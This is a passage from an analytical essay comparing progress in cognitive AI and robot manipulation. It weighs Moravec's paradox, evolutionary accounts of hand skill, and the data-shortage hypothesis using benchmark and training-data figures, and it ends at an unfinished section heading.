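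| Solving olympiad problems at gold-medal level, July 2025 | Picking up a pencil and writing out the answer | At least 17 months |

A robot may soon be able to write out a proof with a pencil. GPT-6 Astra has already painted pictures with a cheap robot arm, and writing isn't obviously harder. If a robot did it tomorrow, the lag between cognitive AI and robot manipulation would have shrunk from more than 25 years to less than two, which looks like rapid convergence.

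Much of that pattern is an artefact. If AI mastered the thinking task in a pair in 2020, the lag observed by 2026 can't be more than six years. Robots haven't yet learned the tasks that will take them 20 years, so those tasks don't appear among the recent successes. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers measure survival using only patients who have already died.

A fairer count includes the tasks that robots can't yet do reliably. Rivière and Denain's list includes six household tasks, such as cooking and watering plants. A language model could have described how to do any of them in 2020, but by February 2026 robots were reasonably reliable in the laboratory at two, laundry and tidying. The typical lag for this group is therefore more than five years, but how much more is unknown.

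The answer also depends on whether special-purpose machines count. In 2018 two engineers at MIT solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.38 seconds with a machine that had a motor for each face. The following year, OpenAI's humanlike robot hand took minutes and usually dropped the cube on the hardest scrambles. If the MIT machine counts, handling the cube was easy. But that machine can't do anything else, just as the chess computers could only play chess.

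The fairest comparisons are therefore between two specialist systems or two generalist ones. It is reasonable to compare a general-purpose language model with a robot foundation model, but this has only been possible for the last few years.

### How fast do failures fall?

The relative rate needs the same tasks at two dates, for both kinds of work. METR's research comes closest. It models the odds that an AI fails a task as

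odds of failure = e^(β log₂(*t*/*h*))

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's time horizon, and β is how sharply tasks get harder as they get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are 1, meaning the AI fails half the time. With METR's typical β of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by about 1.8. At one doubling every 131 days, they fall about fivefold each year.

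METR has estimated a trend for only one physical task, driving with Tesla's self-driving software. Using public records of how far the cars travel before a driver has to take over, METR estimated that the driving time between takeovers doubles about every 20 months. Takeovers per hour therefore fall by a factor of about 1.5 a year, much more slowly than failures at software tasks.

Driving is mostly perception and navigation, though, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR also collected scores for 18 simulated robot-arm tasks but does not discuss a trend in them. Few fixed sets of robot tasks have a long record of results. This is partly because testing requires either large-scale simulation or real hardware, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out.

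What remains are comparisons between one model and a later one on the same tasks.

| Task set and models | Success | Successes multiplied by | Failures divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, simulated manipulation: GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% to 22.5% | 25 | 1.3 |
| Google's unfamiliar robot tasks: RT-1 to RT-2 | 32% to 62% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer: GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 65.7% to 72.6% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
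| *Humanity's First Exam*, vision reliability: GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.9% to 90.2% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, mathematical and symbolic reliability: the same models | 92.5% to 98.3% | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Robots are catching up remarkably fast if progress is measured by the increase in successes, but failures have fallen most in mathematical and symbolic tasks, followed by vision and then manipulation. Failures are the relevant measure for an employer deciding whether a machine can work alone, because a person has to fix each one.

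The table can't support a precise ratio because the intervals between the models differ, developers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their newest model, and a 25-fold gain from 0.9% mostly reflects how low the starting point was. OpenAI's figures for computer use suggest that not all cognitive work is advancing quickly. GPT-6 Astra cut failures on those tasks by a fifth, about the same proportion as on the robot tasks.

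### Widening or narrowing?

Newman argues that the gap is widening, since nearly all the visible progress in AI is in work done inside a computer, and robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try. The level gap supports this argument, and so does the relative rate when one counts failures.

METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen the case. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect should be largest where a computer can run an experiment and check the answer without physical trials. METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks of this kind. Even a 1.4-fold acceleration would keep widening cognitive AI's lead unless robotics also sped up.

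An older version of the argument attributed the gap to resources. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a robotics forum, cites the smaller number of robotics researchers and investors' doubts about returns. One participant put the cost of experimenting with a useful two-legged robot at $100,000 or more, compared with $2,000 for a laptop. The robot figure now looks out of date, since Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500.

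The argument that the gap has narrowed is based on how quickly robots have completed recent manual tasks once companies attempted them. The clearest example is the Robot Olympics, where robots did most of Holson's tasks in under four months, sooner than he had expected. The time lag also supports this view, as does the relative rate if it is measured by successes.

The trend could continue because robots have started to benefit directly from progress in cognitive AI. Language models can now control robots on their own, though slowly. Anthropic found that newer language models were also better at supervising a VLA and recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Supervision still usually made the VLA's results slightly worse, but the strongest language models improved them on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone.

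Computer use offers a precedent. In the original OSWorld tests, more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even when the model had planned the right steps. METR found in 2025 that time horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for reasoning and software, but growing at a similar rate. A skill can therefore be far behind in level while its lag in time stays constant and fairly short. If manipulation followed the same path, robots would reach each milestone a few years after cognitive AI, however wide the gap looked at any given time.

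Nobody has yet shown that robot manipulation follows the same path as AI computer use. A mouse click is easy to repeat and can't cause physical damage, and the robot results that suggest convergence come mostly from the past year. There is better evidence that the gap in ability has widened since 2015 than that the time lag has shrunk, though both could easily be true.

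## Does the evolutionary age of motor skills explain the gap?

Evolutionary age explains only part of the gap. Our ancestors were grasping things long before anyone did mathematics, and mathematics has been easier for machines. But vision is older than the human hand, and computers could recognize objects long before they could handle them. The finger control that is hardest for robots is also much younger than walking. The explanation fits better if it includes how strongly natural selection favored each skill, but it is then harder to test.

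### Moravec's argument

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection keeps improving a skill for as long as survival depends on it, so the oldest skills have had the most improvement.
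2. Highly refined skills run mostly without conscious effort, so they feel easy.
3. An engineer who wants to rebuild a skill has to match all that refinement, so the oldest skills are the hardest to rebuild.
4. Seeing and moving therefore feel easy but are hard to build. Reasoning feels hard only because evolution has barely begun to work on it.

Moravec's favorite example was arithmetic. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that people picture digits as complicated shapes, so they take minutes and use a vast number of neurons to do sums that a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do in milliseconds. The most gifted mental calculators are about 100 times faster than the average person, but computers are millions or billions of times faster.

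The argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to engineering. Bird flight has evolved for over 100 million years, yet engineers built faster aircraft within decades by using a different method. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, replies that a plane still can't dive into the water to catch a fish. He argues that people want machines with specifically human abilities, and that only something built like a brain will have them. That may be right for a household robot, but a warehouse robot needs only a narrow set of abilities, which engineers could build without copying the brain.

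### Erdil's revision

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that age can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil attributes this to communication being under little selection pressure for most of its history, because communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly. By this reasoning, a skill should be hard to rebuild in machines only if it is old and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction.

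Erdil also explains differently why such skills seem easy. Strong selection on a trait leaves little variation between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so a skill that varies little looks easy. Erdil therefore proposes a rough rule that AI should automate a task sooner when the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, is larger. Mental arithmetic, where the gap is 100-fold, fits this rule well.

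The test has exceptions, and Erdil treats it as only one signal among many. Adults barely differ in skill at tic-tac-toe, since nearly all of them can play it perfectly, but a beginner can program a computer to play it. It is also hard to compare people with equal training, because everyone practices handling objects all day from infancy, while few people practice mathematics for even an hour a day. People may be similarly good with their hands partly because they have all had so much practice.

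The more important part of the revision concerns what the brain does better than a machine. Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, each active between 1 and 100 times a second, which is roughly equivalent to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over the billion seconds before a person turns 30 or so, the total is

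(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) × 10⁹ = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

Erdil (2025) writes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the largest AI training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2023. AI models also see much more data than a person does. Erdil concludes that if they still can't do something people can, the brain must have a better learning algorithm for it.

That conclusion is sound for language models but weaker for robots. Physical Intelligence's π0 was trained on 10,000 hours of robot data, or about two years of a person's waking life. A robot with so little experience may lack data as well as a good algorithm.

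Erdil also made a rough estimate of how long the search for better algorithms might take. Developers had already used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI, and physical limits suggest that evolution used no more than 10⁴⁵. Erdil assumed that the amount needed was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16% to 20% chance of success by then. Erdil cut this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate is for human-level AI as a whole, so it can't be used to tell whether manipulation will take longer than reasoning.

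### How much skill fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

Erdil puts the genome at 400 megabytes and Zador puts it at about a gigabyte at most, but the difference hardly matters next to what the brain would hold. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much as the genome. Zador counts the bits needed to specify where each connection goes. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion connections need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

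A genome can specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and genetically similar worms have largely the same wiring. The human genome can only contain rules for growing the brain's wiring.

Erdil and Zador draw different conclusions from this. Erdil thinks the genome provides the brain's overall design, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that people learn everything else during their lives. If so, Moravec's "billion years of experience" would be experience in building good learners rather than a store of skills.

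Zador thinks that most animal behavior is innate, and that evolution has compressed it into rules for wiring the brain. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dig. On this view, evolution is a slow kind of learning that has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, and Moravec was close to the truth.

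Zador's laboratory later tested whether a small set of rules can encode a skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary neural network on a task, then trained a much smaller network to serve as its genome by predicting the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. They used the small network to generate a new full-sized network and measured its performance before it had any training of its own.

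| Task | How much smaller the "genome" was | Performance before training | Performance of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500 times | Nearly as good as the trained network | |
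| Running, in simulation | 4.9 times | Nearly as good as the trained network | |

So the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but that doesn't prove evolution stored no skills, since a network's skill can take up far less space than its wiring. But even 3,500-fold compression is far less than the 100,000-fold or more that a human brain would need. Running also allowed the least compression of any task at near-full performance, though performance fell only modestly when the researchers compressed the network further.

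The experiment gives mixed support to Erdil's idea that evolution mainly produced a better learner. On photographs, the generated networks started ahead but improved no faster than ordinary ones. On simulated running, they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. The ordinary networks had often learned odd tricks, such as sliding the simulated body on its back, that they had to unlearn.

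Erdil's account seems closer to the truth for the human hand. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that people need years of practice to refine walking and grasping, which other mammals can do almost from birth, and suggests that this may be a drawback of giving the brain's cortex direct control over movement. The nerve connections behind that control also develop late. *Corticospinal Tract Development, Evolution, and Skilled Movements* (Roze, Dubacq and Welniarz, 2025) reports that in monkeys they are absent at birth and multiply as the animal grows. Evolution seems to have equipped people to learn hand skills such as folding a shirt, rather than to be born with them.

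### Vision is ancient but gave way quickly

Computers learned to recognize objects sooner than we would expect if a skill's evolutionary age made it hard to rebuild. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years and have depended on their eyes for most of that time. Deep learning took only from about 2012 to 2015 to overtake practised people at labelling photographs.

Computer vision looked permanently hard partly because researchers lacked suitable computers. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that the main ideas behind deep learning existed in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but nobody ran them on graphics processors until decades later.

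A defender of Moravec could reply that engineers borrowed from evolution. The successful networks apply the same small detectors across the whole image, an idea their designers took partly from the visual cortex. These networks also needed far more labelled examples than any child gets. Zador mentions a system trained on over 10 million questions and answers about images. To match it, a child would have to ask one question every second for several months without sleeping.

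The reply is reasonable, but if a borrowed design, more data and faster chips can make up for 500 million years of evolution within a few years, then a skill's age doesn't indicate how long it will take to automate. Robot hands could improve as quickly as computer vision did if someone finds the right design and enough data, though vision still isn't completely solved in 2026.

### The hand is much younger than walking

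The basic nerve circuits for walking are very old. The little skate, a fish, moves its pelvic fins in a walking-like motion. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2022) explain in *Little skate genome provides insights into genetic programs essential for limb-based locomotion* that it uses genes and nerve cells similar to those of land vertebrates. The circuits therefore probably existed in the last common ancestor of skates and land vertebrates, 473 million years ago.

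Skilled hands evolved much later. In most mammals, signals from the motor cortex reach the muscles through intermediate cells in the spinal cord. Humans and other dexterous primates also have direct connections from the motor cortex to the nerve cells that drive the hand and finger muscles. *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system* (Lemon, 2019) reports that a genetic mechanism for keeping these connections into adulthood is present in baboons, orangutans and chimpanzees but not in marmosets or bushbabies. Placental mammals appeared only about 100 million years ago, so a feature found only in some primates must be younger than that.

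The human thumb is younger still. In *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021) modelled the muscle that pulls the thumb across the palm and calculated how much turning force it could produce in fossil hands. They found that efficient, humanlike thumb movement appeared about 2 million years ago and that the earlier *Australopithecus* lacked it, even if its muscle was as strong as a modern human's. The model covers one muscle and one joint, and other researchers prefer earlier dates. *Metacarpal torsion in apes, humans, and early Australopithecus* mentions a proposal that human ancestors could already press the pads of thumb and finger together 6 million years ago.

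| Ability | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Basic circuits for walking | At least 473 million years |
| Direct connections from cortex to hand muscles' nerve cells | Less than 100 million years |
| Humanlike use of the thumb | 2 million years, or up to 6 million for a simpler pinch |
| Abstract thought | Less than 100,000 years, by Moravec's estimate |

The evolutionary age of a skill doesn't fully explain how hard it is for machines. If it did, machines should have mastered abstract thought first, then hand use, then walking, from the newest skill to the oldest. Abstract thought did come first, but robots could walk and run before they could use their hands well. Humanoids are a weaker test because walking upright is only a few million years old, but four-legged robots also learned to walk before robot hands became skilled.

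One defense of Moravec is that the hand still relies on ancient circuits. Takei, Oya and Seki (2026), in *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally distinct premotoneuronal systems*, recorded nerve cells in macaques while the animals gripped something between finger and thumb. A typical cell in the older spinal pathway contributed about four times as much to the activity of a muscle it drove as a cell in the newer, direct pathway from the cortex. Cells in the older pathway activated groups of muscles together, while those in the newer one fine-tuned individual muscles. The samples were small (14 cells from the older pathway, all in one monkey, and 19 from the newer), but the results suggest that evolution added fine control to an existing system rather than replacing it.

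It is hard to give hand skills a single evolutionary age, but that doesn't support the argument that older skills are harder for robots, because robots do best at the older kind of grasp and have most trouble with the hand control that evolved most recently. According to Xu, Mawase and Schieber (2024), in *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control*, marmosets can grasp an object only by closing all five digits around it, while macaques can pick up something as small as a louse egg. *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex*, a study of bushbabies, concludes that early primates probably grasped with all their digits too. Amazon's Vulcan picks up a wide variety of goods without anything like a macaque's pinch. GPT-6 Astra could hold a block firmly in a humanlike hand but could hardly turn it with the fingers.

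The human advantage in manipulation must lie mostly in sensing and control, because the difficulty doesn't seem to come from moving the fingers separately. Xu and colleagues explain that people can't move one finger without some movement in the others, because tendons, soft tissue and shared nerve signals link them. A robot hand with a motor for each finger doesn't have this limitation.

### Did selection pressure make up for lost time?

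Erdil's version explains the hand better, since strong selection could have refined it quickly. Karakostis and colleagues suggest that better thumbs gave human ancestors a significant advantage around the time they began butchering animals systematically and using stone tools habitually. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared 95 living and extinct primate species and found that those with relatively long thumbs tended to have larger brains. Relative thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex, which includes the areas that plan and direct movement, but not to the size of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate it. Skilled hands may therefore have required a lot of additional brain tissue.

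Research on mice also suggests that usefulness matters more than evolutionary time. Newborn mice have direct connections from the cortex to the nerve cells that drive their muscles, but lose them within about three weeks. Roze and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched off the gene *Plexa1* in the cortex. The mice kept more of these connections and became better at handling pieces of pasta, though they remained far less successful than monkeys. In dexterous primates, a change in how the body regulates the same gene preserves the connections. Evolution could therefore have preserved them long before primates appeared. Roze and colleagues suggest that keeping them may have brought rodents no advantage, though nobody has direct evidence for this.

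The revised theory is hard to test because nobody can measure past selection pressure independently. Robots learned to walk before they learned to use their hands, which Erdil's supporters can explain by saying that selection on hands was unusually strong. If the order had been reversed, they could have said that hands were too young for selection to have refined them. Because the theory could explain either result, the actual result gives it little support.

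### Can reasoning do without the older skills?

Narayanan raises a different objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animals developed over hundreds of millions of years, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn. Moravec partly agreed, writing that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They disagree about whether a machine can reason without that support.

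Zador assumed in 2019 that abstract reasoning in AI would need the support of sensorimotor skills. He recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first, and thought that human intelligence might then be only a small step away. At the time, AI could not load a dishwasher and fell short of a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Seven years later, reasoning has advanced further than physical skill: AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, while robots can still do only part of the work of loading a dishwasher.

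The mathematics that AI systems did in 2026 is therefore good evidence that a machine can do at least some abstract reasoning without a body or an animal's motor skills. *Humanity's First Exam* also suggests that the abilities are separable, because models were much better at logical deduction than at counting objects.

Narayanan could still reasonably answer that language models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that this text contains a great deal of secondhand knowledge about how objects behave. A model may have picked up the foundations from its training data instead of doing without them. Mathematics may also depend less on those foundations than law or management does. But the secondhand knowledge that was evidently enough for proving theorems has not been enough for turning a block in the fingers.

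### Moravec's forecasts for 2010 to 2040

Moravec also used biology to predict when robots would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, so to forecast progress he needed to know how much computing a brain does.

He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, roughly 10 times a second. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions:

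10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this part of the retina, so scaling up by weight gives 7.5 × 10¹³, which Moravec rounded up to 10¹⁴. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his estimate had risen from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in *Mind Children*. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Erdil considers one H100, a common AI chip, roughly equal to a brain in raw processing power. An H100 costs far more than $1,000, but Moravec's deadline for that price is still several years away.

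Robot development has not followed Moravec's schedule. He expected four generations of robots, each with the mental power of a more advanced animal, and gave dates for the first and last.

| Generation | Instructions a second | What Moravec expected | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like, by 2010 | 20 billion | Simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage | Robots vacuum, but by February none had taken a full trash bag out of its bin and tied it shut |
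| Mouse-like | 100 billion | Learning on the job from rewards and penalties | Robots normally stop learning once deployed |
| Monkey-like | 5 trillion | Learning quickly by imitation and by rehearsing in simulation | Partly achieved; companies claim learning from a single demonstration |
| Human-like, by 2040 | 100 trillion | Abstract reasoning, added to the abilities of the earlier robots | Reasoning arrived early, but without those abilities |

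A shortage of computing power can't explain why the first generation of robots missed its 2010 date. Moravec repeated that forecast in 2008, when an ordinary desktop computer already had about half the power he thought a lizard-like robot needed. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) had described machines capable of autonomous manual work as "finally" within reach.

Moravec also got the order in which abilities would develop wrong. He expected robots to repeat the course of evolution about 10 million times faster, with reasoning last. This seems to conflict with his own paradox, which says that reasoning is the easy part. He seems to have meant reasoning grounded in a robot's experience of the world, which robots still largely lack, but he did not foresee how good AI would become at reasoning without that grounding.

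Moravec said what would prove him wrong. He wrote in Scientific American that if robots had as much computing power as a brain and still couldn't master some human or animal skill, researchers would have to find out what brains have that computers lack. Manipulation now looks like such a skill. Even GPT-6 Astra, which is too large to run on board a robot, fails at turning objects in the fingers. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, argued in the 1970s that computers were already powerful enough and that AI needed a theoretical breakthrough. He was wrong about the computers of the time, but robot hands in 2026 may well need a better algorithm, unless they mainly lack data.

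## Is the gap a shortage of training data?

A shortage of data explains the gap better than the evolutionary age of motor skills does, but not completely. Robot models improve as developers add recordings of people and robots handling objects, and the best can now learn a short task from a few minutes of examples. But general-purpose language models have learned to do simple manual tasks, apparently without much robot data. One robot model has now trained on about as many hours of object handling as a person spends awake in a lifetime, yet it is still less dexterous than a child.

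### Skills that leave no record

Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as "a statement about the challenges of data sparsity". Engineers can program a skill into a machine if they know how the skill works, or train a model on examples if they have them. Chess programs of the 1980s relied on programming, and language models rely on examples. Both methods have been hard to apply to manipulation. People don't post instructions online for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because they already know how and couldn't put it into words anyway. The company compares this to learning the violin, where even an expert's instructions are only a starting point for practice.

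Physical Intelligence accepts Moravec's view that evolution tuned people for physical tasks, and uses it to explain why people can't describe what they do. But the company is more hopeful about machines, which it thinks might need only a few years and enough recordings to learn a skill that took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Computer vision fits this account well, since it improved suddenly once researchers had large collections of labelled photographs. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, because it builds its products from robot data.

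The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had taken over routine work with clear rules but not work that depends on skills people can't explain.

Polanyi's paradox also applies to recognizing a face or writing a persuasive paragraph. People can't fully explain how they do either, yet machines have learned to do both. A persuasive paragraph is itself a record of the skill, and the web has billions of paragraphs, but a clean pan doesn't record the arm movements that cleaned it. On this view, robots lag because handling things leaves no usable recording unless someone sets out to make one.

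### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a large language model. Robots had nothing close to that much training data, he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

The calculation is

years = (tokens × words per token) / (words read per minute × 525,960),

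where a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word, and 525,960 is the number of minutes in a year. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and a person reads 240 words a minute. That is 11.25 trillion words, or about 89,000 years of reading. Goldberg's round figure corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. OpenAI has disclosed more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, which comes to at least 59,000 years. The imaginary reader never sleeps, and would need three times as long at eight hours a day.

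On the same scale, π0's 10,000 hours of robot data come to just over a year. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model announced on November 9, 2026, had far more. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) gives the amount of each kind of data used to train it.

| Training data | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a language model, at reading speed (Goldberg) | About 880 million | 100,000 |
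| GR00T 2: first-person video of people | 403,000 | 46 |
| GR00T 2: people using hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| GR00T 2: robots under teleoperation | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| GR00T 2: total | 436,500 | 50 |

Language models therefore still have about 2,000 times as many hours as GR00T 2. If only teleoperation counts, the ratio is about 37,000.

### Why an hour of video isn't an hour of reading

Hours are a poor unit for this comparison because an hour of video contains far more data than an hour of reading. A person reads about 14,000 words in an hour, which take up less than 100 kilobytes, while an hour of compressed video might take up 250 megabytes. At that rate, GR00T 2's human video would come to about 100 terabytes, compared with perhaps 75 for Goldberg's text, so the 100,000-year gap has already closed when measured in bytes.

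But most of those bytes add little new information. Each frame of a video is nearly the same as the one before, and a factory worker who repeats a 20-second movement for an hour provides 180 near-copies of it. Text is much denser, because a page of mathematics can hold the result of months of work.

The recordings also leave out part of what the robot has to learn. A language model is trained on text to produce text, so every word is an example of the output it needs. A robot model has to produce motor commands, and ordinary video contains none. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that video of human hands also lacks touch, the turning forces at the joints and the limits of any particular robot's motors. NVIDIA's recordings include head and hand tracking, which lets software convert a hand's path into a path for a gripper, but the tracking doesn't show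 how hard the hand was squeezing.

World action models get around part of this problem. They can learn how scenes change from any video, even one with no robot in it, as NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* explains. When GR00T 2 puts a part into a slot, for example, it predicts both the arm's movement and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

The figure of 100,000 years is how much text language models happened to use, and no one knows whether robots need that much data. Goldberg expects them to need more, because he considers their task more complex. But children become skilled with their hands in a few years, so it must be possible to learn from much less.

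### What more data bought

The clearest evidence that data helps comes from EgoScale, a project in which NVIDIA researchers pretrained a model on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video with estimated hand positions. They then added about 50 hours of people working with gloves, wrist trackers and cameras placed as on the robot, and only about 4 hours of robot data. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000. NVIDIA (2026) called this the first "dexterity scaling law".

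Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours is 4.3 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 9.5 percentage points. If every further doubling added the same amount, the robot would complete everything at about 170,000 hours. The gain per doubling will probably change, though, and two data points can't show when. According to the survey, it is also unclear how much of the gain depended on the robot's hand, which closely resembled a human one, although the pretraining also helped a three-fingered hand.

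GR00T 2 used more than 340,000 hours of human video and is still far from completing all its tasks. In a controlled comparison on 72 real-robot tasks, its task progress rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added more human video. These tasks differed from EgoScale's, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier trend, but it shows that a curve from one set of tasks can't predict how much data manual work in general will need.

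Small amounts of the right data had a much larger effect. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations, 71% after fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, and 95% after five, a twelvefold drop in failures. *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's own announcement (Docca, 2026), reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) without demonstrations. That figure counts every task the robot completed at least once, so the 40% average is a better guide to reliability.

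According to 易, the five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one graphics card. Physical Intelligence needed eight hours of data to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out, but the tasks aren't equally hard. NVIDIA's demonstrations lasted only about half a minute each, so its tasks were short.

The demonstrations don't have to come from the same robot. In one test, a robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper after seeing only people do it, and it succeeded 65% of the time. A robot arm trained on recordings of people assembling a toy truck with hand-held grippers succeeded at the task 60% of the time. In both cases the robot still needed some general data about how its body moves. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the smaller of its robot models can adapt to a completely new body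 with a few hours of data.

Developers ran all these tests on their own models. An academic study supports the same conclusion but suggests counting the places and objects in the training data rather than the hours. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law, so each doubling in the number of training places or objects cut the remaining error by a similar proportion. Once the researchers had enough demonstrations for each place or object, extra ones barely helped. After training on varied data that four people collected in one afternoon, robots succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar settings.

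If that holds more widely, much of the 100,000-year gap is irrelevant, because a thousand hours of data from a thousand kitchens could be more useful for training than a million hours from one assembly line.

### Robots that manage without robot data

Physical Intelligence's model without robot pretraining failed at the Robot Olympics, and the company concluded that language models can't solve physical tasks by themselves. It argued that telling a robot to pick up a knife is useless if the robot doesn't know how to pick anything up.

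GPT-6 Astra's results nine months later showed that this argument was too strong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. These are probably partial-credit scores, since other researchers measured a partial-credit score of 29.0 for Astra and a lower success rate. Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave no success rates for Fable 5.2 on real robots. Even so, a general-purpose model's score more than doubled from one version to the next, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 now beats most models trained specifically to control robots.

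Defenders of the data hypothesis can reply that these models learned from data too, possibly including robot recordings. That may be true, but if any data about the physical world counts, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute, because almost any success can be credited to data. The narrower version, that robots need recordings of movement, is easier to test. It looks wrong for choosing an object and moving it somewhere, but it could still be right for precise insertion and for turning objects in the fingers, where Astra did badly.

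GR00T 2's results show another way to improve without more recordings of movement. NVIDIA had it assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. Working alone, it succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. When NVIDIA added a reasoning model to plan the work, check each step and deal with problems such as dropped parts, the pair succeeded 97 or 98 times. Most of the failures therefore happened because the robot had no way to notice a mistake and try again, not because it had never learned the movements.

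The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain self-driving cars. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a robotics company's announcement, points out that cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so millions of drivers produced data every day. Driving never had manipulation's data shortage, and it doesn't require dexterous hands. Yet it took many years to automate, and METR's estimate for Tesla suggests that progress is still slow. Plenty of data doesn't guarantee quick progress, particularly where a rare mistake can kill someone.

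GR00T 2's 436,500 hours of training data equal about 75 years of a person's life, at 16 waking hours a day, which is another reason to doubt that the gap is a shortage of data. Erdil's argument that the brain must have a better learning algorithm was weak when robot models had only 10,000 hours, and the larger total strengthens it. The argument still isn't conclusive, because a child learns by touching things and seeing what happens, while most of GR00T 2's hours come from watching people.

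Data and algorithms are hard to separate because a better algorithm needs less data. When a robot learns a task from five examples, its developers may have supplied more pretraining data or found a better way to use it. NVIDIA changed both with GR00T 2, which has a different design from the company's earlier robot models and was trained on far more video. Only the 72-task comparison isolates the effect of the video, which was a gain of 20 points.

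### Goldberg's case for engineering

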